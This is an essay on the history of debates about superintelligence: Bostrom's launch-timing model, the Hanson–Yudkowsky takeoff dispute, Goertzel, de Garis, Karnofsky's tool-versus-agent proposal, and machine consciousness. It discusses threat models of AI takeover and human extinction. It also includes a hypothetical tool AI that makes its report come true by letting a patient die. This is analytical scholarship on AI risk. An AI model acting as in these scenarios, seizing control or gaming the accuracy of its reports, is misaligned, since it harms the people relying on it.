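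Häggström had criticised Bostrom in 2016 for nearly the opposite reason. Bostrom had written in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, and Häggström feared that politicians might take this literally. He had the same fear about the 2026 paper. Both times, he objected to basing policy on a single ethical premise taken to its limit.

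One reader objected in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the same reasoning would have justified any earlier generation in gambling everything on a slim chance of immortality. The arithmetic supports this, since a generation with forty years left would maximise its expected years of life by accepting a 96 per cent risk of extinction in return for a 4 per cent chance of 1,400 years. If several generations had taken such a bet, humanity would almost certainly be extinct.

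Another reader rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to eleven years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 6. In this example, even moderate concern for future generations removes most of the case for hurrying.

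Bostrom answered several commenters, though not Häggström. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He regarded it as one part of a more plausible view, a part that might get some votes in an imaginary parliament of moral theories. He also defended its relevance on the grounds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. He answered the point about the patient's right to choose by saying that one can work out the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. He said the 97 per cent figure marks the point where life expectancy stops rising, not a level of risk he considers acceptable.

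These replies are reasonable, and philosophers often explore a premise they do not fully accept. But Bostrom did not always state the premise along with the conclusion. In the abstract, he writes that developing superintelligence is "not like playing Russian roulette", without saying that his comparison with surgery works only if future people don't count. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think the paper gave his overall opinion.

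Some readers proposed other ways to save people now alive, such as better medicine for ageing or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. If medicine sharply reduced deaths from old age, fifty years of safety research might mean no more deaths than ten years would now. He doubted that many people would choose to be frozen, and noted that research on ageing had been slow. But he never estimated the chance of a breakthrough, which in his model could change the best length of the wait by decades.

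### How far Bostrom changed his mind

Bostrom's conclusions in 2003 and 2026 differ mostly because he counted different people. In the earlier example, the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Counting only people now alive, the best date to launch it is a little over nine years away, when the risk is 19 per cent. If one instead counts every future generation, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, and assumes that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the best date is about thirty-eight years away, when the same yearly decline has brought the risk from superintelligence below 1 per cent.

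Bostrom had also noticed long before 2026 that the person-affecting view favours speed. He discussed this at the end of *Astronomical Waste*. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that anyone who holds the view has more reason to rush ahead with dangerous technologies, because otherwise almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. The 2026 paper developed a few paragraphs of the book into a full model.

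His emphasis had changed. For two decades he had used the impersonal view to argue that safety should come before speed, and he now developed the other side of the argument while companies were racing to build superintelligence. He also seems more worried that people might never build it. He told one commenter that speed might matter partly because it reduces that risk, though he called his views on this tentative. The worry is consistent with his 2002 definition of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent stagnation.

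He still takes the danger seriously. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he thought a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make it vastly safer, but doubted that commercial and national rivalry would allow one. That matches the paper's advice and is compatible with what he wrote in 2003 about building superintelligence soon but with great care. He left open how long he would wait if future generations counted, a question for another paper that he said "might never get done".

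## Disputes among those who took superintelligence seriously, 1994 to 2013

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe depends on one project getting far enough ahead to control the world. Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years researching AI, statistics and hypertext at Lockheed and NASA, had long disputed that premise, although he expected machine minds to transform the economy.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

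In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that AI would prove so hard that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone could write a program to match its intelligence. People might instead copy the program already in the human brain. A programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as he understands the language it is written in. Similarly, scientists who could model each small part of a brain and record how the parts connect could run a particular person's mind on a computer without knowing how it thinks.

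Most of the consequences follow from uploads being cheap to copy. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and one of them becomes an upload. A copy of her could pay off the loan for its hardware and live tolerably on $15,000. If she is willing to be copied, she will keep making copies until competition among them lowers the wage to about that level. Lawyers who need $40,000 to live will have to find other work, and a large share of all contract lawyers will be copies of her. Hanson thought a few willing uploads in each trade would be enough to cause this.

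Uploads could also run faster than people. Hanson calculated that an upload with a body seven millimetres tall might live about 260 times as fast as a human and give off 16 watts, enough to make it glow. Fast copying would bring back natural selection, because uploads who liked making copies, and who thought even a short or hard life worth living, would soon outnumber the rest.

Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and he still advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than delay or segregate them. That is good advice for people who own property, since they would gain from the boom while wages fell, but people who live on their wages would depend on the tax. The uploads' willingness to live on so little is weak evidence that their lives would be good, because selection would have removed the ones who minded.

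In this scenario the economy grows explosively although no mind is wiser than a person's and no single owner is in charge.

### Hanson's questions for Vinge

Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, Minsky and Moravec, to comment for the 1998 debate on the Extropians' list about Vinge. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) granted that almost anything might happen if humanity's descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because it fitted the same change into a few years, and Hanson wanted to know why it would happen so quickly.

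Hanson understood Vinge to think that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Another subscriber, Hal Finney, suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the current pace, the economy might double every two years, which was probably slower than Vinge had in mind.

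Vinge declined to defend a timetable. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would follow superhuman minds. This was a little harsh, since Vinge's 1993 essay did argue for speed, but his forecast was not very informative when its two most likely outcomes were so far apart.

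Hanson himself expected growth to jump. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, from a fast one limited only by the world's wealth. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch in about a century and a half. *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) modelled history as a series of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a steady doubling time far shorter than the one before. He then brought his estimate forward to the next century.

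Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that another jump of that size would speed up growth between 60 and 250 times, so that a world economy that doubled every fifteen years would double in a week to a month. Dividing fifteen years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months instead. The main weakness is that he was predicting a third jump from only two earlier ones.

### Could one project outrun the world?

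Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where such a jump would come from. In 1998, Yudkowsky described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures" (quoted in Hanson 1998). Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That was plainly untrue, so he thought progress must depend on many small insights that take years to learn. Clark (1998), in *Singularity*, called this a good point but asked what would happen if machines began discovering small insights at an astronomical rate.

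Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter at length on a blog they shared. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that can improve one another and keeps its improvements secret until it can undercut nearly every industry on Earth. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right unusually early, yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come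 from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that help a leader get further ahead, such as a few crucial design choices or early successes that make later ones easier. Leaks, shared standards and firms that need one another's products have the opposite effect. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

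*Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson wrote for IEEE Spectrum that year, gives an economist's reason for doubting that one breakthrough can do so much. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a huge improvement in one usually makes the whole tractor only slightly better.

Yudkowsky answered that humans had invented farming, science and computers with the same brains. They had improved their tools and methods but could not rewrite their brains. Engelbart's mouse, for example, did not change his engineers' brains. An AI that understood its own code could improve the part of itself that makes improvements, so he thought past growth rates were a poor guide to what it would do.

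His best evidence was human evolution. Natural selection had worked on humanity's ancestors at a roughly constant rate, and later gains in intelligence had not taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. Human brains have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzee brains, but people can do far more than four times as much with them.

Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson used one forecast for every possible invention. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points, but he thought a self-improving AI might do much more in a month than double the economy. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over whatever might come next, and that Yudkowsky's theory did not fit history. If changes to the process of invention mattered most, he argued, the arrival of human culture should have accelerated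 growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three accelerations look similar in size. He added that a machine able to rewrite itself would not necessarily have the wisdom to do it well.

Evolution suggests that somewhat better brains can be enormously more powerful, but humans took over from the apes through millions of people sharing what they learned over many thousands of years, not through one individual. That history matters more in this debate than in others because it is closer to Hanson's picture of progress. Engelbart's failure shows that a team with better tools can still fall behind, but the evidence is limited because his team could not copy its best engineer or make him think faster.

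### The growth equation

A simple equation makes the disagreement about self-improvement precise. Let *I* be the ability of a machine, or of a whole industry, that works on improving itself, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵃ

Here d*I*/d*t* is the speed at which ability grows, *k* sets the overall pace, and *a* determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further gains. If *a* is 1, a machine that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and its ability grows exponentially. If *a* is below 1, ability still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite ability after 1/(*k*(*a* − 1)) years when *I* starts at 1. The table assumes that ability starts at 1 and that *k* is 0.1, so growth begins at 10 per cent a year in every case.

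| *a* | First doubling | Second doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 19.4 years (infinite at 20) |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 9.99 years (infinite at 10) |

The infinities mean only that the equation stops applying, as Solomonoff said of his own. The first column matters more in practice, because the first doubling takes between five and eight years in every row. Somebody who watched only that doubling could hardly tell whether a thousandfold gain was ten years away or six hundred. The equation also leaves out the possibility that improvements run out, because *I* never levels off for any value of *a*.

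### What would show the value of *a*

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the problem to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same multiplication on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi ran the experiment safely because he understood uranium, and he would have been in great danger if he had merely extrapolated from his graph. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood intelligence nearly as well.

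He set out several kinds of evidence, which point in different directions:

- In chess, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant amount to a program's rating, which suggests poor returns.
- Better chess software has helped far more. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power.
- Human evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step.
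- Scientists publish exponentially more papers, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

These facts can all be true because they concern different things, such as the returns on hardware, software and the number of researchers. None of them gives *a* directly, because *a* depends on what happens when the researchers themselves improve, and the historical record only shows how technology improves when people with unchanging brains do the research.

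Computer chips come closest to providing a measurement. Suppose chip power doubles every two years, but only because research effort doubles every four years. If AI systems took over the research, and their research effort were proportional to their chips' power, *a* would be 2 minus the ratio of the two doubling times, or 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. If effort had to double as often as power did, *a* would be 1. Yudkowsky noted that Intel's chips had improved faster than its research spending grew, which by this calculation puts *a* above 1. But the calculation, like Solomonoff's, leaves out the time that factories and experiments would take even if the researcher thought a million times faster.

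Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew on different traditions for deciding which evidence to trust. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better by recalling when they finished last year than by planning it in detail. Hanson's use of past growth rates follows the same approach. Yudkowsky appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a pattern in past data may break down once the behaviour behind it changes. Both rules are sound, and the choice between them depends on whether AI is more like a continuation of past growth or a change in what produces it.

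Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a model of returns and test it against history. He did not expect this to show when an intelligence explosion would happen. History could rule out some values of *a*, but finding the right one would require data on machines that do research.

### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers had restated Good's argument in 2010 in a form that is easier to attack one step at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

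1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon afterwards" within decades. For the first premise, he argued that undirected evolution had produced intelligence and that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. For the second, he argued that engineers can usually extend the method that produced a technology. Human reproduction is an exception, because parents have long produced human-level intelligence without being able to raise it at will.

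The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. In Chalmers's later wording, which Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each machine can design one 10 per cent better than itself, the seventy-third successor is a thousand times as able as the first machine. Here *a* is 1 if every generation takes equally long to build, and higher if better designers also work faster.

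Chalmers used the term "defeaters" for things that might prevent an intelligence explosion, including disasters, a lack of interest in building the necessary machines, and deliberate prevention. He also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit and whether each gain might make the next one smaller, but he expected the main obstacles to come from motivation rather than ability. His conclusion is therefore weaker than Good's "unquestionably", and it allows for the halt that Yudkowsky now wants, which would be a form of deliberate prevention.

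### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel accepted that an intelligence explosion could happen and was trying to build a machine capable of one. In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle most kinds of intellectual task. The institute also gave him the title of Director of Research, although by his account OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

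After Goertzel wrote about the project in 2010, many of the institute's supporters commented that they hoped it would fail. One told him that going ahead without being certain it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied that October in an essay republished by the think tank IEET. He rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

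He could not find a clear argument for this, so he put one together from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a sudden takeoff is fairly likely.
4. Unless the AGI is provably friendly, such a takeoff will probably end with a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

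Goertzel found the first claim plausible. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed many times without collapsing. He expected progress to be gradual until a machine had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and thought a sudden takeoff was possible only after that. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth claim was, and thought experiments with early systems would help show what it depended on.

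He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Such a proof would rest on current physics, which might turn out to be wrong, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might come close to being provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He preferred to make artificial toddlers, robot butlers and other early systems, study how they behave, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

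One of the institute's defenders answered that Goertzel had misunderstood the second claim. The worry was less about a machine losing human values than about programmers never getting those values into it, because they underestimate how complicated values are. Changes in human values over the centuries don't answer this worry, since human brains were there throughout to receive the changing values.

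Goertzel was right that showing a disaster is possible does not show that it is likely. But he granted that AGI might wipe out humanity, so Good's case for preparing even if the chance is small still applies. His practical disagreement with the institute was about whether people can learn from early systems before meeting a dangerous one. If progress is gradual, as he expected, they probably can. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with what the two agreed on, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that humanity was already on a risky course.

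### De Garis's war over godlike machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains from specialised hardware, expected people to kill one another over superintelligence before any machine killed them. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of times more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would regard building them as humanity's highest purpose, "Terrans" would see them as a mortal threat, and a third group would want to become artilects themselves.

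De Garis reasoned that the Terrans would have to attack first, because they would be helpless once the machines existed. He expected billions of deaths, because both sides would be fighting over the survival of the species with late twenty-first-century weapons. Even so, he leaned towards the Cosmists.

De Garis's forecast of war assumes a slow takeoff, since people can't organise a war over something that arrives in a week. It also assumes that large numbers of people will care about building godlike machines for its own sake, whereas companies and governments have had more ordinary reasons for building powerful AI, such as profit and fear of rivals. But De Garis was right that somebody who expects extinction may consider force justified. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres that break a treaty rests on the same reasoning, although he wants governments to agree on the rules first so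 that they never have to bomb any.

### Karnofsky's proposal to build tools

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered the institute as a possible recipient of donations. GiveWell (2010) published his view that it was not a strong opportunity for donors and his promise to learn more. Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons in full in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*.

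Karnofsky argued that the institute's own plan was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched on a Friendly AI it had designed and let it remake the world, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the institute's proof that the design was safe. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this one would allow no tests.

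He thought a tool would be safer than an agent, and his example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores many routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. In his view, nearly all software already worked as a tool, so it was natural to expect that very intelligent software would too. He argued that such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone and could help people work out how to make agents safe. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

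Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a program. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users may be unable to check the reasoning and have to trust the answer. Designers could tell the machine to give only reports that people understand and that prove accurate. In one reader's example of how that might go wrong, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that death is certain. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the report accurate and the treatment free.

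He also disputed that most software works by giving advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, and trading programs buy and sell too quickly for anyone to approve each order. A systems administrator who joined the discussion said that at work he would write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act on them without his involvement so that it would stop interrupting him.

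The administrator's experience is the best objection to Karnofsky's proposal, because it applies even if the tool is safe. People turn good tools into agents to save themselves work. Language models later followed this path. They began by answering questions, and they became very capable without obviously pursuing goals of their own, which fits Karnofsky's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Companies then gave them access to computers and trained them to carry out long tasks.

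### Karnofsky's change of mind

In 2012 Karnofsky had treated the lack of support from experts as strong evidence against the institute, because he assumed that AI researchers had good counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which he wrote in about 2016, explains why he no longer believed this. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in the field. He got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have any concrete reason to dismiss the danger.

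The reception of *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky even more. He had found its message similar to the institute's, though clearer, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack the book. Instead, Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he followed used his distinction between tools and agents, so he doubted that the distinction could explain their earlier silence.

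Karnofsky had also come to think that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, might make an agent easier to build than a tool. Neural networks were much harder to inspect than he had hoped, so a tool might not be able to show its reasoning. He concluded that the tool approach was more likely to fail than he had believed, but not that tools were useless.

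Most of this change concerned what other people thought rather than the arguments themselves. That is reasonable, since he had relied on experts and then found that there were hardly any. But it does not answer his objection that a Friendly AI would have to work without being tested. Yudkowsky came to share that worry, and it is now one of his main reasons for wanting a halt.

### The same disputes in the 2020s

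Goertzel still rejects the Scary Idea. In October 2025 he answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argued that a mind's values develop together with its intelligence, from how people build it and what they use it for, and he wanted many groups to develop AGI openly instead of leaving it to a few companies. In essays from 2023, Hanson compared fear of AI to the fear any generation might have of its distant descendants, whose values will differ from its own whether or not they are machines.

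The argument about small insights also continues. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, predicted that AI systems able to do AI research would make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. One critic objected that most of the work is turning vague ideas about intelligence into something a machine can measure and improve without cheating. Patel replied that researchers already have such measures, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

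Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. This supports Hanson's view that a few brilliant ideas are not enough. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more of it artificially, and Patel expects AI systems to be able to do that work too.

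## Whether machines could be conscious: the early figures' answers, 1950 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky could argue about how quickly machines would improve without deciding whether the machines would feel anything. A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling a burn. The early figures often ran together three questions about machine consciousness: whether a machine could have experiences, how anyone could tell if it did, and whether it would matter to how dangerous the machine is or how people ought to treat it. Answering one does not answer the others. A person can consistently believe that machines might suffer, that no test could prove it, and that a machine that feels nothing could still kill everyone.

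### Turing, Jefferson and the sonnet

In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson attacked the idea of thinking machines in a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons in London. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. It would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and not merely signal it, which he called "an easy contrivance".

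Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he also proposed his test. Goncalves (2020) traces the test to a controversy between Turing and several other scientists, including Jefferson. Turing pointed out that, by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, nobody could know that another person thinks. Turing wrote that people avoid this problem by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of his opponents to drop the objection once they saw that it applied to people too.

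Turing then imagined an oral examination in which the machine is asked why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day. It answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day," which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up.

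This is a strong reply about how anyone could tell whether a machine has feelings. But people judge that others have feelings partly because they share the same kind of brain and ancestry, and a machine might give the same answers as a person through a very different process. Turing did not claim to have settled whether the machine would feel anything. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but thought people could decide whether machines think without solving the mystery.

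Turing was too hopeful about persuading his opponents. Jefferson had said that talk of "wireless valves" thinking was enough to make one despair of language, and he was still attacking the idea in a radio discussion with Turing, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think? (1952)*. Language models can now easily pass the sonnet examination, but people disagree as much as ever about whether they are conscious.

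### Good's zombie world and Minsky's suitcase

In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven suggested teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it whether it is a person. The first robot to say yes would qualify (Harris 2022, *The History of AI Rights Research*). But an honest robot might be mistaken. Language models raise a further difficulty, because they learn from text by people who say they have feelings, and developers then train them in how to answer the question, so their answers are evidence of little except how developers trained them.

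Few people at the time thought the matter urgent. Wiener, discussing machines as slaves in the same volume as Scriven, set aside the question of cruelty because he did not think anyone would feel responsible for a machine's welfare. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a problem much sooner than people expected.

In a 1970 remark that lukeprog reproduces, Good described what could be lost if unconscious machines replaced people. He called the result a "zombie world" and thought it would be worth nothing, but still better than a mostly miserable society, whose value he considered negative. For example, if ninety people have lives worth minus one each and ten have lives worth plus two, the total is minus seventy, so the zombie world, at zero, is better. By the same arithmetic, it is worse than any society whose members are mostly glad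 to be alive, so Good's remark is not a general argument for letting machines take over.

Bostrom explained in a 2004 paper how such a world might arise without a catastrophe. If minds that devote no resources to enjoyment, or that hand their work over to unconscious programs, are more productive, competition may gradually eliminate the others. In *Superintelligence* he compared the result to a Disneyland without children.

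Minsky thought the mystery of consciousness was mostly a confusion of words. He called consciousness a "suitcase" word that people pack with many different abilities, such as remembering what they were just thinking, describing it and having a model of themselves. People aren't very good at these things. Nobody can report how they recognise a face or choose the next word of a sentence, whereas a program can keep a complete record of its steps. Harris quotes Minsky's 1991 conclusion that "some machines are already potentially more conscious than are people".

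That is true of self-knowledge, but a bank's computer also logs everything it does, and hardly anyone believes it feels like something to be one. Minsky would have answered that once researchers had explained every item in the suitcase, nothing would be left over. He may have wavered. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an opening speaker at the Extropians' reunion that January recalled that Minsky first dismissed consciousness as irrelevant and late in life called it the most important issue. But this is one person's recollection, and Minsky's 2006 book *The Emotion Machine* still treats consciousness as a suitcase.

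### Moravec's pattern

In *Mind Children*, Moravec contrasted two ideas of what makes somebody the same person over time. One is that a person is a particular body. The other, which he held, is that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever they run on. He called the rest "mere jelly."

He imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who is awake. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program that imitates it, and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and the program. When the patient can no longer notice any difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer.

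A pattern can also exist twice. If the surgeon had scanned the brain without cutting it, two people would have woken up who remembered the same childhood. Moravec accepted this, and thought that somebody restored from a backup after a fatal accident would have lost only the time since the backup. Kurzweil also pointed out that the original would still be lying there. In Partisan Review (2000), he imagined the copy recalling visits to his Aunt Edith and announcing that the technology really works. The copy would say this whether or not it was the same man, and even if it felt nothing.

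### The Chinese room and Kurzweil's answer

Searle published the best-known argument against conscious programs in 1980. He imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book. He knows no Chinese, so he identifies the symbols "entirely by their shapes" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules to match their symbols with others, which he copies out and passes back as answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

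Searle used the argument against Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He argued that a man who had never heard of chess could win games by following a rule book, and that Deep Blue had likewise beaten Kasparov without knowing that it was playing chess. He accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process with the process itself. Nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious.

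Kurzweil answered the following month that the man in the room is only the central processor. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. He wrote that he understood English even though none of his neurons did. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, added that the man would have to work for perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Searle replied that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, the whole system can't either.

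Kurzweil and Moravec were right that the man's ignorance proves little, because a whole often has properties that its parts lack. Their answer removes Searle's reason for being certain that the system understands nothing, but it does not show that the system understands anything.

Kurzweil also said he meant a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, not a simulation, and argued that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. Searle thought this hid the problem, because a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in giving the right answers but not in having the thoughts that go with them. The stomach example favours Searle here, since anyone can check whether the pizza has been broken down, but nobody knows how to check whether an artificial brain is conscious.

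Searle's position was narrower than Kurzweil made it sound. He denied only that a program could by itself give a machine the power to cause experiences. He accepted that an artificial brain could in principle be conscious without neurons and with a different chemistry, provided it had that power. He also admitted that he could not prove a computer was not conscious, any more than he could prove it of his chair. Judging from extracts that Amara Angelica posted to the Extropians' list in July 2001, Kurzweil's longer response was that the same reasoning would show that human brains understand nothing, since neurons do not know what their signals mean. Searle could answer that people know from their own case that brains understand, but that leaves him without an account of what brains have that programs lack.

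Moravec argued that an observer finds it useful to treat a humanlike robot as having beliefs and feelings, and will also credit it with the ability to interpret others in this way. The robot can then interpret itself, which Moravec thought was enough to give it an inner life. Putnam and Searle had objected that, under a sufficiently contrived interpretation, the jostling particles in a rock would also count as a mind. Moravec accepted this and said that such minds were merely out of reach. His concession makes it hard to see why anyone should bother to preserve a particular mind by copying it, since every rock would already contain every possible mind.

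Kurzweil also predicted that machines would say they were conscious and that people would come to believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious", and that once people know a machine shuffles symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness. Turing had noticed this reaction in 1950, when he wrote that people stop being impressed by an ability once somebody describes its mechanism. People might be just as unimpressed by a poet if somebody described the poet's brain neuron by neuron.

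The prediction concerns what people will believe, so it could come true even if Searle was right about machines. Kurzweil wrote in his letter that we cannot objectively measure subjective experience. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he would believe a machine was conscious if it validly passed the Turing test, but he did not believe the language models of the time were conscious.

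### Chalmers's silicon brain

David Chalmers turned gradual replacement, which Moravec had used to show that a person could survive, into an argument about experience. In a 1995 paper he supposed that surgeons replace somebody's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Because every chip does its neuron's job, the person behaves in the same way throughout and says the same things.
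2. Suppose that the finished silicon brain has no experiences. They must then have disappeared during the operation, either suddenly or gradually.
3. They are unlikely to have vanished suddenly, because that would mean that a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none.
4. If they faded, then halfway through the person sees a dull pink and sincerely insists that it is bright red. A rational, attentive person would be completely wrong about their own experience.
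5. That is very hard to believe, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the chips guarantee the same reports whatever happens to the experience, so the reports are no evidence that it is still there. Searle had imagined the same operation with a horrified patient who goes blind while hearing his own voice say that he can see. Chalmers had a good answer to that version. The patient's silent panic would involve new thoughts, which could not occur in a brain whose every part works as before. But this does not exclude a patient whose experience fades without his noticing. Chalmers admitted that this was logically possible and argued only that it was implausible.

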